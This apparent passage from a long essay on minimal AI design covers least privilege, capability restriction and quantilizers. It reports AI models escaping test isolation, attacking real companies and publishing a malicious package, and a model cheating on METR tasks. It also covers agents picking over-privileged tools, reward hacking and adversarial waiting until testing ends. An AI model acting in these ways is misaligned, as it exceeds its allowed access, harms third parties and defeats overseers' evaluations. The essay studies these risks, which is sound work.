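| Scanning brains and running them as software | Medium | Medium | High | Low |
| Alignment research | High | Low | High | Low |
| Persuading governments to halt AI development | High | Low | Low | High |

A developer who mainly fears that the AI will manipulate its operators should choose the engineering. One who fears that it will build weapons should put the engineering last, and might prefer persuasion. If the main danger is an AI that learns to improve itself, alignment research and brain emulation look like the worst choices, because both teach it how minds work. Brain emulation looks much better to a developer who fears an AI that is good at outwitting opponents, as long as nobody tries to stop the project.

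The ratings also depend on how much of the act the AI does. It might need only optics, chemistry and some anatomy to design a brain scanner. It would need to know which details of a brain matter to thought to turn the scans into running software. With access to the finished copies, the AI could also study extremely detailed models of fifty people. If people wrote the software, the AI could know much less about minds, but the project would take longer. Similarly, an AI that only designs the chip-destroying machines needs to plan around opponents less than one that also directs them.

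A single "high" might be enough to kill everyone. Yudkowsky counts the ability to build nanotechnology as enough to do this, yet he prefers an AI with that ability to one with expertise in people. This makes sense if he cares most about whether operators can notice and correct a problem, because an AI that understands chemistry but not people might form a lethal plan and hide it badly.

These rankings assume that an AI can be strong in one column and weak in another. If skills carry over very easily from one column to another, an AI able to do any of the four acts might rate "high" in every column.

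### Later replies

In *A central AI alignment problem*, Soares predicted a "sharp left turn", a point at which AI systems start to work very well in areas far beyond their training. Soares expected their alignment not to carry over to those areas. If so, a minimal AI could pass every test of its limits and still exceed them once it began the pivotal work.

A later review, *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, also presents the opposite case, that alignment generalises further than capabilities do. It attributes part of the disagreement to different assumptions about how much an AI acts on its own and how much people supervise it, and its conclusion is mostly pessimistic. A Task AGI that checks with its users should benefit from supervision. But supervisors can catch only what they understand, and a pivotal AI would have to work out things that its makers couldn't.

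Carlsmith's *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* criticises a central argument of Yudkowsky and Soares's book. Carlsmith's wider plan is to control the motivations and options of increasingly powerful AIs well enough to use their labour safely. This is closer to Ngo's first proposal than to a single pivotal act, and it lets developers start with AIs far too weak to invent nanotechnology.

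By late 2026, AI systems had also made great progress in the fields the two men discussed, settling several famous mathematical conjectures and designing new proteins. This supports Ngo's expectation that AIs would do original science before they could take over the world. It also gives some support to Yudkowsky's view of generality, because general-purpose models designed the proteins. None of this work has ended the acute risk period, so nobody has yet refuted the claim that there are no weak pivotal acts.

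## Least privilege in computer security, and its use for AI capability

Least privilege, a rule in computer security since the 1970s, is much like the minimality principle. Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder wrote in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) that every program and every user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". A privilege is something the system allows a program or user to do, such as reading a particular file. The rule is mainly meant to limit the damage from accidents and errors, and it resembles the military practice of telling people only what they need to know.

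Saltzer and Schroeder also wanted systems to deny by default, refusing every request not explicitly allowed. If an administrator forgets to allow something a program needs, the program stops working and somebody complains. If administrators instead list what they forbid and forget an entry, everything seems to work normally, and the gap can stay open for years.

Another of their rules is to keep the protection mechanism small and simple. Ordinary use rarely reveals an unwanted way into a system, so somebody has to read the code line by line, which is practical only if there isn't much of it. MIRI has a similar reason for demanding that developers understand what each part of an AGI computes.

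### Cutting a program down to its job

Suppose a website lets people upload photos and runs a small program to shrink them. The program only needs to read the upload folder and write to the thumbnail folder, but an administrator in a hurry runs it from an account that can do anything on the server. The program also has a bug that lets a photo with a malformed header make it run instructions hidden in the file. An attacker who uploads such a photo can now read the customer database, delete the backups and use the server to attack other machines.

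If the program can only read one folder and write to the other, the same attack does much less damage. The attacker can look at other people's uploads and replace the thumbnails with rubbish. They might also leak private photos by saving them as thumbnails, since the website publishes those. But they can't reach the database or the backups, even if the administrator doesn't know about the fault.

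The remaining damage comes from permissions the job requires. The program can't shrink the photos without access to them.

Yudkowsky's principle applies reasoning similar to least privilege to an AI's thinking. Developers won't find every alignment error in advance, so they should leave out capabilities that could make the errors they miss more harmful. But a learned capability is much harder to leave out than a permission.

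The operating system keeps a list of permissions outside the program, and an administrator can read the list and delete an entry without changing the program. A model's capabilities are somewhere in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and nobody has a list of them. Developers find out what a model can do by testing it, and a poor result may only mean that they asked in the wrong way. A capability they don't want may also share many of its weights with one they do want, as the ability to drive red cars would with the ability to drive blue ones.

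(The vocabulary is unhelpful here. In Saltzer and Schroeder's glossary, a "capability" is an unforgeable ticket proving that its holder may use something, which makes it a kind of permission.)

### Permissions for AI agents

The easiest way to apply least privilege to AI is to restrict the model's tools without changing the model itself. An AI agent is a model that carries out tasks with tools such as email, file storage and payment systems. *Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents* (2025) describes agents that could by default call any tool at any time, even when an attacker might be controlling them through text they had read. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) also found that agents typically had access to every tool, whether or not the task needed it, and that writing a policy to limit this access was still an unsolved problem.

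Agents are easier to restrict than employees in one respect. A company assigns employees' permissions by role because it can't redo them for every task. An agent's task arrives as text, so software can work out a set of permissions as it hands over the work. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) tested this approach and found it feasible. However well an agent reasons, it can't misuse a password that nobody issued to it, though a more capable agent might be able to steal a different one.

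Working out what a task needs is also hard. If someone asks an agent to arrange a trip to Lisbon, it may need to read some of their email, write to one hotel and pay up to a certain amount. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) calls for limits on several levels, including which tools the agent can see, whom it can contact with them, how much data they return and what authority it can pass to a sub-agent. If software estimates what the task needs, an attacker who manipulates the prompt might get it to grant more than the user intended. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) notes that the estimate can also be too narrow for the agent to do legitimate work.

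Agents given several permitted tools often pick one more powerful than they need. For *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) built 544 simulated scenarios to measure this. Each had three low-privilege and three high-privilege tools, any of which could do the job. For instance, an agent asked about a calendar could use a tool that reads only the calendar, or one that also opens the user's email and files. The researchers made some calls to the low-privilege tools fail with errors unrelated to permissions, such as a lost connection.

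Six of the eleven models used a high-privilege tool needlessly in more than 30% of scenarios. The rate for Qwen3-8B, a small open model, was 64.9%, while Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10%. High-privilege tools were used much more often after other tools failed. GPT-5.2 chose one first only 5 times, but turned to one 13 times after trying one low-privilege tool and 35 times after trying two. A person whose first two tools had failed might well do the same, so this is weak evidence of any wish for power. It does suggest that agents are most likely to use unnecessary privileges when a task is going badly.

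Telling an agent what privileges each tool has helps reduce its needless use of high-privilege tools. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026) ran the same scenarios on eight models and found that such labels cut this use by up to 19.3 percentage points, or half, while irrelevant labels in the same format didn't reduce it. With an added instruction to use the least privilege, the best configuration completed 51.1% of scenarios without a high-privilege tool, up from 18.8%. Almost half the scenarios still weren't completed this way, so the labels are useful alongside enforced limits but can't replace them.

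### A test with an open internet connection

Before releasing its Claude models, the AI developer Anthropic tests how well they can break into computers. In a "capture the flag" exercise, the model gets a fictional scenario and has to find a piece of secret information on another machine. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases in which a model broke into a real organisation's systems during such an exercise, and Anthropic later found a fourth.

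The exercises didn't require internet access, and according to the prompts, the models had none. In fact, the models could reach the internet because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that ran the test environment.

In one exercise, the fictional target shared its name with a real company's website. Claude Opus 4.7 couldn't reach the fictional target, so in four runs it attacked the real one, taking passwords and getting into a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another exercise, an unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it identified the system as unrelated to the exercise.

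Claude Mythos 5 went furthest. It found instructions telling a fictional company's staff to install a nonexistent package from PyPI, the public site where most Python programmers get their packages. If Mythos 5 published a malicious package under that name, the company's computers would presumably install it. Publishing required a PyPI account, which required an email address, which required a phone number. Mythos 5 tried and failed to find money for a phone number, then found a free email provider that PyPI hadn't blocked, opened the account and published the package. The package was online for about an hour, and 15 real systems ran it. One belonged to a security company that scans new packages for malware. Mythos 5 obtained that company's credentials and used them to get further into its systems.

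Nobody had given Mythos 5 a PyPI account or the security company's credentials. It had one surplus permission, the network connection, and used it to get both. The photo program would have done nothing with an accidental network connection unless an attacker had taken it over. A surplus permission is much more dangerous in a system that can look for uses for it. Anthropic describes the techniques in the three cases as basic, such as exploiting weak passwords.

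The mistake was also a failure to deny access by default. A sentence in a prompt can describe a restriction but can't enforce it, and this one made matters worse because the models could mistake the real systems they found for part of the simulation. None of the prompts specified which systems the models were allowed to attack. Anthropic acknowledged that it and Irregular should have checked every route to the internet before the tests and watched the logs during them.

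In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment. In September, it changed its mind and attributed them partly to biased reasoning, in which the models explained away evidence that they were on the real internet, and partly to recklessness. Its researchers had rerun Mythos 5 from various points in the incident, with clearer signs that the systems were real. The model became more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but kept attacking until the evidence was unambiguous. In a simulated version of the incident, it took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models did so about 30% of the time, though only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated.

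Anthropic believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the test environments had been isolated as intended. This seems right, since the models used access that somebody had left open. But isolation isn't always enough, because the barrier is itself software and a capable enough model may find a fault in it. Nine days before Anthropic's first report, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped from an isolated test by exploiting a previously unknown vulnerability, and had then entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

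Least privilege could have prevented Anthropic's incidents, but it offers little protection when a task requires the access that the model abuses. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate test in which the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took unauthorised actions there too. In such cases, developers would have to limit what the model can do with the access. They couldn't do that in these tests, because they were measuring the model's ability to break into computers.

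### Least privilege inside the model

Some researchers have tried to apply least privilege to the capabilities themselves. Rauba, Seputis and colleagues (2026), in *No More, No Less*, define a model's privilege as the computation it can reach while answering a request. Much of that computation consists of multiplying by large matrices. They replace a matrix W with a product of two others, B and A, and keep only the first k pieces of it:

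W(k) = B₁A₁ + B₂A₂ + … + BₖAₖ

Here B₁ is the first column of B and A₁ is the first row of A. A lower k leaves the model fewer pieces to compute with, and it can still compute at a higher k anything it could compute at a lower one. Extra training keeps the model usable when k is low. An operator could then choose k for each request without running several models.

Moderately reducing k in a small model that judged whether strings of brackets were balanced barely affected its judgments of easy strings but made it misjudge hard ones. The researchers also turned down selected parts of another small model, which made it worse at chemistry while it did about as well at other subjects. They warn that someone might recover a suppressed ability through clever prompts or further training.

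The setting k measures an amount of computation, so developers still have to find out by testing which abilities a given value allows.

Vanagas, Mačijauskas and Lopata (2026), in *Capability-Gated Language Models*, adapted the method to give different users different restrictions. They worked mainly with Qwen3-1.7B, a model small enough to run on a laptop. They could restrict it at 84 places, with ten levels at each, which gave 10⁸⁴ possible settings. They searched for settings that lowered its scores on questions about hazardous biology, chemistry or cybersecurity but preserved its performance on harmless related subjects and its fluency. They chose the settings using half the questions and tested them on the other half.

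On the new questions, the suppression shrank by half or more, and performance on harmless subjects fell more than it had in the search. The researchers found no acceptable setting for cybersecurity. They had decided to tolerate up to a 10% rise in perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. The cybersecurity setting that raised perplexity the least raised it by 12%, and it didn't lower the cybersecurity score at all on the new questions.

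This could mean that cybersecurity knowledge comes bundled with general competence. The knowledge may also have been in parts of the model that the method doesn't restrict, which Vanagas and colleagues consider possible. The result comes from one technique on a very small model. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) had more success with cybersecurity by training removable modules into a model from the start, in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*.

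Vanagas and colleagues found a more general difficulty when they combined restrictions. When they restricted both biology and chemistry, each restriction remained about as effective as before, but the model's performance on harmless subjects was less predictable. Of 92 harmless questions that the model answered correctly under each restriction alone, it got 3 wrong under both together.

To see why, suppose the model scores the right answer 1.0 above the best wrong one, and each restriction reduces that margin by 0.6. The model still answers correctly under one restriction, with a margin of 0.4, but gets the question wrong under both, because the margin falls to −0.2. Vanagas and colleagues prove that this kind of loss has no general limit. Two restrictions that each do no measurable harm could together remove every harmless answer a developer wanted to keep.

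Permissions can be tested one at a time. If a photo program needs neither the network nor the database, it works just as well without both. A developer who wants to remove ten capabilities from a model can't rely on ten separate tests, because the model may work without any one of them but fail without several. Ten restrictions can be combined in 1,024 ways, so the developer would probably test only the combination they planned to use. If it failed, they would have little idea which restriction to give up.

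### A limit on learning only what a task needs

*The Fundamental Limits of Least-Privilege Learning* (Stadler, Kulynych and colleagues, 2024) proves a theorem that applies to a narrower problem than building minimal AI, so it does not rule out minimal AI altogether.

Suppose you want a company's software to judge whether you are smiling in a photo, but you don't want to send the photo. Your phone instead sends a numerical summary, called a representation. Call the photo X, the correct label (smiling or not) Y, and the summary Z. Ideally, Z would help the company work out Y and reveal nothing else. Let S be any other attribute of the photo, such as your age.

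Some leakage is unavoidable, because the label itself says something about other attributes. If young people smile more in photos, then knowing that you are smiling is a clue to your age. Stadler and colleagues therefore count only what Z adds for somebody who already has the label. By their definition, Z satisfies least privilege with parameter γ if, for every attribute S,

Pr(best guess of S from Z and Y is right) / Pr(best guess of S from Y alone is right) ≤ 2^γ

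The summary reveals nothing beyond the label when γ = 0, and can at most double someone's chance of guessing any attribute when γ = 1.

They measure usefulness in the same way, by how much Z improves a guess about the label:

I(Y; Z) = log₂ [Pr(guess of Y from Z is right) / Pr(guess of Y without Z is right)]

The theorem assumes that the label is never certain, so P(y | x) > 0 for every photo x and label y. Under this assumption, Z cannot satisfy least privilege with parameter γ and also have I(Y; Z) > γ. This means a summary always reveals at least as much about something else as about the task. The same trade-off holds if usefulness is measured by mutual information, the standard measure of how much one variable tells you about another.

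For example, if half the people in a set of photos are smiling, a blind guess is right 50% of the time. A summary that raises this to 80% improves it by a factor of 1.6, so I(Y; Z) is about 0.68. There must then be another attribute for which the summary improves the best guess by a factor of about 1.6 or more, even for someone who already knows whether the person is smiling.

The proof depends on any photo being able to have either label. Learning the label then never rules out a photo, so for some attributes, the summary reveals at least as much to someone who already knows the label. The summary also carries at least as much information about the photo as about the label, because the phone computes it from the photo alone. If the photo determines the label, the trade-off can disappear. For example, if the task is to say whether a number is even, your phone can send only the answer.

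Stadler and colleagues also trained networks to recognise 12 attributes in a set of about 13,000 photos of faces. For every task, the network's summaries revealed some other attribute more than they helped with the task itself. For instance, a network trained to recognise smiles produced summaries that helped reveal whether the person was white. When they trained the networks to hide the attribute that leaked most, a different one leaked instead, which they call a "whack-a-mole" effect.

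None of this shows that an AI able to design batteries must also be able to manipulate people. The theorem is about facts that someone could infer from a summary of data such as a photo, not about an AI's skills. It also covers every attribute, including contrived ones that nobody would mind revealing, whereas the developers of a minimal AI only need to exclude dangerous capabilities. The networks could in fact hide a particular attribute fairly well.

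The theorem does count against the hope that an AI's internal state could contain only what its task requires. Suppose an AI reads its operators' laboratory notes and judges which experiments look promising. Such judgements are uncertain, so the theorem's assumption plausibly holds, and the AI's summaries of the notes would reveal something besides how promising the experiments are. That might be a harmless detail of the chemistry, or who wrote the notes and how carefully they check their work. The developers could train the AI to hide the writer's identity, but they would then have to look for whatever leaked instead. The theorem doesn't address whether the AI would ever use such information.

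## What would be limited: quantilizers and other measures of cognition

The minimality principle has no agreed unit of measurement, whereas an administrator who applies least privilege can count permissions. Yudkowsky also calls it the "Principle of Least Everything", but developers can't always reduce everything at once. A model with less training may need to think for longer, and an AI that knows no psychology may need to know more chemistry to finish the same job.

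To find the least powerful AI that could carry out a pivotal act, developers first have to choose what to measure. They could measure training compute, thinking time, breadth of knowledge, the length of the tasks the AI completes unaided, the strength of its search, or the number of dangerous thoughts it has.

### Compute, thinking time and knowledge

Training compute is the amount of arithmetic used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one addition or multiplication. Governments could cap it by law, partly because it is easy to measure. Training GPT-4 probably took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Among models of similar design, more compute reliably improves scores on well-defined tests. It usually brings new abilities too, but developers can't easily predict which ones.

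A model can also be dangerous with very little compute. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, took about 1/100,000 as much compute to train as GPT-4 and is better than people at its one task. A model trained with as little compute that was as good at designing viruses would look harmless by this measure.

A fixed amount of compute also yields better performance each year. In image recognition, the compute needed for a given level of performance has fallen by a factor of about 2.5 a year, so after five years it is about 1% of what it was. A developer can also use little compute to train a small model on a large model's answers, and the small model's own training compute then greatly understates its ability.

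Thinking time, the compute or text a model uses on a single task, can make up for weaker training. OpenAI's o3 model probably used 10²¹ to 10²² FLOP on each question in a set of abstract puzzles, although a competent person can answer one in 10 to 100 seconds. The upper figure is about 1/2,000 of the compute used to train GPT-4.

A strict limit on thinking time would prevent that kind of performance. It would have less effect on skills the model already has, since a chess grandmaster can play very well with only a few seconds per move. The AI might also get around the limit by splitting a long job into short ones and leaving itself notes.

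Developers can estimate a model's breadth of knowledge with exams such as MMLU, a widely used test that covers 57 academic subjects. A low score would not show that a model is safe, because a narrow expert in explosives would score badly and still be dangerous. These exams also measure only what a model can answer today, so an AGI's score would not show what it might know after a week of reading.

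### The length of a task

The research organisation METR (2026) estimates the "time horizon" of AI models. It pays skilled people to attempt a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take when they succeed. It then gives the same tasks to a model. A model with a two-hour horizon succeeds half the time on tasks that take a person two hours, however long the model itself takes. GPT-2, released in 2019, had a horizon of two seconds, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in 2025, had one of 50 minutes.

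This measure is closer to what the minimality principle needs than compute is, because a pivotal act would be a long project. When METR recalculated its estimates for 14 models on a new set of tasks in January 2026, most stayed within the earlier margins of error. But a different kind of task can give a very different estimate. In early 2026, estimates from another benchmark, WeirdML, were almost four times as long.

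A more serious problem is that the measure has since become hard to apply to the strongest models. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, only 5 of METR's 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more, so few tasks are left that can test these models. In June 2026, METR tried to measure OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found that the model cheated. Its horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted the cheating as failure, 71 hours if METR excluded those attempts, and more than 270 hours if METR counted them as success. METR considered none of these figures robust.

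A model that cheats has found a way to score well that its designers didn't want, which is what a minimal design is supposed to prevent. If the testers count cheating as failure, which seems fair, the model looks weaker because of the behaviour that makes it dangerous.

A single time horizon also averages a model's performance across fields. In METR's tests, Claude Opus 4.5 did poorly on tasks of two to four hours, most of which concerned cybersecurity. Another model could have the same horizon and be much better at breaking into computers. Serious harm also doesn't always take long, and the models in Anthropic's incidents needed only basic techniques.

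Compute and task length therefore track a model's general capability reasonably well, but they are a poor way to tell whether it has a particular dangerous ability.

### Strength of search and the quantilizer

Developers could instead limit how hard an AI searches for a good plan, an approach *Arbital* calls mild optimization. Its article *Mild optimization* gives the example of an AI that, asked to paint a car pink, paints the car and stops, without trying to improve the twentieth decimal place of its score.

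Jessica Taylor, a researcher at MIRI, proposed a precise version called a quantilizer. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) introduces it with the example of an AI that has to make money on the stock market and doesn't care whether it causes a crash. An AI that maximises expected profit will cause a crash if that is the most profitable option.

A quantilizer starts from a base distribution, which gives every possible action a probability, such as the probability that a person would take it. The quantilizer ranks the actions by expected utility, keeps the best fraction q of the distribution, and picks from that fraction at random, in proportion to the original probabilities. If the base distribution describes what people do, the quantilizer imitates people when q is 1 and moves toward the best action a person might conceivably take as q approaches 0.

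Suppose there are 1,000 trading strategies, all equally likely, and only the most profitable one crashes the market. A maximiser always picks it. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 picks at random from the top 100, so the chance of a crash is 1%. Picking at random from all 1,000 would give a 0.1% chance, so the quantilizer makes a crash 1/q = 10 times as likely.

It can't do worse than that. Let γ(a) be the base probability of action a, and Q(a) the probability that the quantilizer takes it. Discarding everything below the top fraction leaves a total probability of q, and the quantilizer has to scale this up to 1. An action it keeps therefore becomes 1/q times as likely, and an action it discards has probability 0. If an action lies on the boundary, the quantilizer keeps part of its probability. For every action,

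Q(a) ≤ γ(a) / q

Now let c(a) be any harm from action a that the utility function leaves out, with c(a) ≥ 0. The expected harm is

E_Q[c] = Σ Q(a)c(a) ≤ Σ [γ(a)/q] c(a) = (1/q) E_γ[c]

So the expected cost is at most 1/q times the cost of acting on the base distribution. The developers don't need to know c or which actions are harmful, as long as the base distribution is safe enough on average. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to picking a random apple from a large heap that contains one rotten one.

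MIRI also reports Taylor's proof that no other strategy with the same limit on expected harm does better. If a strategy made some action more than 1/q times as likely as before, all the hidden harm might come from that action, and the limit would fail. The best strategy therefore makes the highest-ranked actions 1/q times as likely as before and drops the rest.

The quantity log₂(1/q) measures the strength of the selection in bits. Each bit halves the share of plans that remain.

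### When the guarantee runs out

Suppose one in a million plans in the base distribution is catastrophic. If a catastrophe has a cost of 1 and everything else has a cost of 0, the expected cost is the probability of catastrophe. With q = 1/1,000, or about 10 bits of selection, this probability is at most one in a thousand.

Suppose that only one plan in a billion achieves the pivotal act. The factor of 1/q that limits the chance of a catastrophe also limits the chance of choosing such a plan.

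| q | Bits of selection | Limit on the chance of catastrophe | Highest possible chance of the pivotal plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 in a million | 1 in a billion |
| 1/10 | 3.3 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100 million |
| 1/1,000 | 10 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million |
| 1/1,000,000 | 20 | None | 1 in 1,000 |
| 1/1,000,000,000 | 30 | None | 100% |

The quantilizer needs a q of about one in a billion to choose the pivotal plan reliably. The formula's upper bound on the probability of catastrophe is then 1,000, which guarantees nothing because no probability exceeds 1.

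A catastrophe isn't necessarily likely when the guarantee no longer holds, but catastrophic plans might score very well. If the goal is to stop rival AI projects, for example, seizing control of every computer would achieve it. If all the catastrophic plans outrank the pivotal one, the top billionth of the distribution contains only catastrophic plans, and the quantilizer is certain to choose one.

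The guarantee depends on how common pivotal plans are relative to catastrophic ones. If the base probability is p for pivotal plans and r for catastrophic ones, an even chance of the pivotal act requires q to be at most 2p, so the limit on catastrophe can't be lower than r/(2p). To keep that limit to 1%, pivotal plans must be at least 50 times as common as catastrophic ones. If one plan in a million is catastrophic, at least one in 20,000 would have to be pivotal. Yudkowsky's much looser limit of 50% would only require pivotal plans to be more common than catastrophic ones.

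Weak search can produce a large achievement only if that achievement was already fairly likely. This is close to Yudkowsky's argument against weak pivotal acts. *Mild optimization* raises the same difficulty: a quantilizer would not reach good long-run outcomes if they are very unlikely on the world's present course.

One in a billion may be too high an estimate. If a project depends on 30 independent decisions, and its staff would get each one right half the time, the chance of getting them all right is about one in a billion. Inventing new biotechnology could easily involve more than 30 such decisions.

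The probability of success depends on whose behaviour supplies the base distribution. A single engineer has almost no chance of copying a strawberry cell by cell, while a thousand people with a hundred years might have a good chance. A quantilizer based on what that team would do might need only a few bits of selection, but it would have to predict a century of their experiments.

### Choosing a base distribution

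It isn't obvious how to get a base distribution from human behaviour. A very good predictor might be nearly certain what a person will do next, which would leave the quantilizer almost nothing to choose from. Developers could vary the imagined situation slightly to widen the distribution, since people often don't choose a plan only because it never occurs to them.

They would also have to show that catastrophic plans are rare. If they drew 3,000 plans and found every one harmless, they could be 95% confident only that fewer than about one in a thousand is catastrophic. To lower that limit to one in a million, they would need someone able to recognise a harmful plan to check about three million and find them all harmless.

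MIRI suggests that a quantilizer is unlikely to build a maximiser to do its work, because that would be a bizarre action under the base distribution. This is plausible if the distribution is drawn from the behaviour of accountants or chemists, but much less so if it is drawn from the staff of an AI company, whose job is to build powerful AI systems.

Taylor also found that quantilizers do badly when they make many decisions in a row. A quantilizer that makes n decisions and applies q separately to each can make a particular sequence (1/q)ⁿ times as likely. With q = 1/2, each decision gets one bit of selection, but after 30 decisions the factor is about a billion. Taylor's far-fetched example is a program that buys or sells one share every minute. Each order is ordinary, but another computer records the orders as ones and zeros and runs them as software, and they happen to spell out a hostile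 AI. Applying q once to the whole sequence keeps the guarantee, but the AI then has to plan everything in advance.

*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) shows that the guarantee also requires a limit on how much better an action can be than its score suggests. Without that limit, the base distribution could look safe on average because a few very beneficial actions offset many harmful ones, and the quantilizer might keep the harmful ones and drop the beneficial ones. Only pure imitation would then come with a guarantee.

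Carey then tried quantilizers on three small simulated tasks with deliberately flawed scores. In one, a one-legged robot was supposed to hop forward but earned its score by leaning forward. An AI trained to maximise the score leaned until the robot fell over. In a pinball game, the maximiser trapped the ball between two bumpers, where it bounced indefinitely.

The quantilizers did better than the maximisers on all three tasks, but they clearly beat plain imitation only on the hopping task, at q = 0.01, and did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two. Pinball should have been their best task, because it was the only one where the theory gave a guarantee. They may have fallen short there because they learned from a limited number of human games and only approximated the ideal distribution. That approximation is also a reason to be careful about relying on the formula for a real system.

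Developers already do something similar when they draw N answers from a language model and keep the one with the highest score. An answer can be chosen only if it is among the N, so its probability rises by a factor of at most N. Choosing the best of 1,000 answers therefore has the same limit on expected harm as a quantilizer with q = 1/1,000. But the base distribution here is the language model's. If the model's worst answers are catastrophic and not especially rare, even a few bits of selection could be dangerous.

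No fixed number of bits is safe for every goal. Goodhart's law is the adage that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. In *On Goodhart’s law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove that the law's force depends critically on how the errors in the measure are distributed. When very large errors are not too rare, pursuing the measure can work against the true goal. The same number of bits might therefore be harmless with one utility function and disastrous with another.

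Developers also can't just increase the strength of optimisation until something goes wrong. *Embedded Agency* distinguishes four ways in which optimising a measure can fail, which appear roughly in order as the strength increases. In the last, adversarial failure, something deliberately exploits the gap between the measure and the goal. This is especially hard to observe in weak systems, partly because an adversary has reason to wait until testing is over.

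### Counting dangerous thoughts

The most direct measure is the number of dangerous thoughts, such as searches across all domains. Yudkowsky wants to keep this number as low as possible.

Suppose each such search has a 1 in 500 chance of producing a plan against the operators, and reviewers miss one such plan in ten. Each search therefore has a 1 in 5,000 chance of disaster. An AI that runs 50 of them has about a 1% chance of disaster, and one that runs 5,000 has a 63% chance. With fewer searches, the reviewers would also have more time for each.

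Dangerous thoughts are straightforward to count if programmers have built cross-domain search as a separate operation that needs permission to run. Today's models have no such operation. A monitor can read the reasoning a model writes down, but the model also does a great deal of computation it doesn't write down, and nobody seems to have a reliable way to count dangerous thoughts in that computation.

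The count depends on what people treat as one thought, so a month-long search could count as one or a million. Even a system with a very low count could be lethal if its single dangerous thought is how to make a virus.

### Why there may be no least powerful AI

These measures don't combine into one scale. Suppose two AIs could both perform a pivotal act. On a scale of 0 to 10, the first scores 9 for physics and 2 for psychology, and the second scores 5 and 6. Neither is less capable in both subjects, so neither is less powerful overall. Mathematicians call this a partial order, in which some pairs can be ranked and others can't. There may be many AIs whose capabilities can't be reduced further without making the act impossible, and no single least capable AI among them.

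To choose between them, developers have to weight each ability by how dangerous it is. If physics and psychology count equally, both AIs score 11. If psychology counts double, the physicist scores 13 and the psychologist 17, so they should build the physicist. If physics counts double, the scores are 20 and 16, so they should build the psychologist. Yudkowsky's preference for engineering over modelling people amounts to weighting psychology heavily, though he has never put a number on it.

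Simply adding up abilities is also too crude, since two abilities can be much more dangerous together than apart. Some comparisons don't need weights, though. If an AI that designs batteries works equally well without knowing any virology, removing that knowledge makes it less capable in one respect without making it more capable in any other. This will usually be an improvement, except where the knowledge would have helped the AI avoid an accident.

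The abilities on a developer's list may also not exist separately inside the AI. Arbital gives the example of people who propose to limit an AGI's ambition by leaving out "drive" or "emotion". They are presumably picturing something like a human mind, which can be clever but unmotivated. An AI that ranks plans by expected utility may have no separate drive to remove, because the calculation that leads it to seek money or computing power is the same one it uses to do the rest of its job.

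Yudkowsky argues that developers need to know what a system's parts do before they can tell which limits are easy to impose. If the system uses mostly the same parts to reason about physics and psychology, an AI that scores 9 in physics and 2 in psychology may be impossible to build. Training compute and time horizons can't show whether the parts are shared, because they describe the system as a whole.

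### Barring a combination

The physicist Anthony Aguirre offers a rival answer that doesn't require finding the least powerful system. In Keep the Future Human's *Executive summary*, which the Future of Life Institute published in 2025, he defines AGI by its autonomy (independence of action), generality (breadth of scope and adaptability), and intelligence (competence at cognitive tasks). Full AGI has all three at or above the level of the most capable humans. Aguirre wants governments to prevent anyone from building full AGI and to encourage "Tool AI" that lacks this combination and stays under human control.

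A Go program is superhuman at Go but can't do anything else. A self-driving car acts on its own, but only on the road. A chatbot can be general and intelligent while leaving every action to its user. Under Aguirre's approach, a developer could raise one or two of the properties to a high level as long as another stayed low. Under the minimality principle, the developer would limit all of them to what the task requires.

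Regulators would find a combination of properties easier to write into law than a weighted sum of abilities. Aguirre proposes strict liability for harm from systems with all three properties, so a developer would have to pay even if it was not at fault. Developers of more limited systems would face less severe rules.

But a narrow system that designs viruses would fall outside the combination and could still kill a great many people, so the approach needs separate rules for especially dangerous subjects. Keep the Future Human does call for risk-based tiers of regulation.

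The three properties are also hard to keep separate. Somebody can make a general and intelligent chatbot more autonomous by connecting it to tools and running it in a loop. In 2025, Aguirre described autonomy as lagging in AI systems. A year later, Claude Mythos 5 published its malicious package without anyone directing the individual steps.

A Task AGI built for a pivotal act might qualify as a tool. It would probably have to be very intelligent and fairly general, but its operators could keep its autonomy low by approving each step. Yudkowsky would presumably object to this, as he did to Ngo's planner, which also left the actions to people.

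Aguirre, however, wants governments to remove the danger by stopping AGI, so his tools don't need to perform a pivotal act. They only have to be useful for things like medicine and research, and they can be much weaker than anything that could disable the world's AI chips.

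## A first AI that does not model human minds

Developers who share Yudkowsky's view that knowledge of people is especially dangerous could try to build a first AGI with almost none of it. Yudkowsky calls such a system a behaviorist genie. According to Arbital's *Behaviorist genie*, its designers would keep it from modelling minds in more detail than an approved class of models allows. It could still understand matter and technology, perhaps well enough to invent nanotechnology.

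The name "behaviorist AI" comes from a comparison on Arbital to the psychologist B. F. Skinner and other behaviorists, who worked when it was unfashionable for scientists to discuss what goes on inside people's heads. A behaviorist AI might know that a factory's lithium arrives late one time in twenty and keep a reserve, but it wouldn't have a theory about what the supplier's manager is thinking or how to change her mind.

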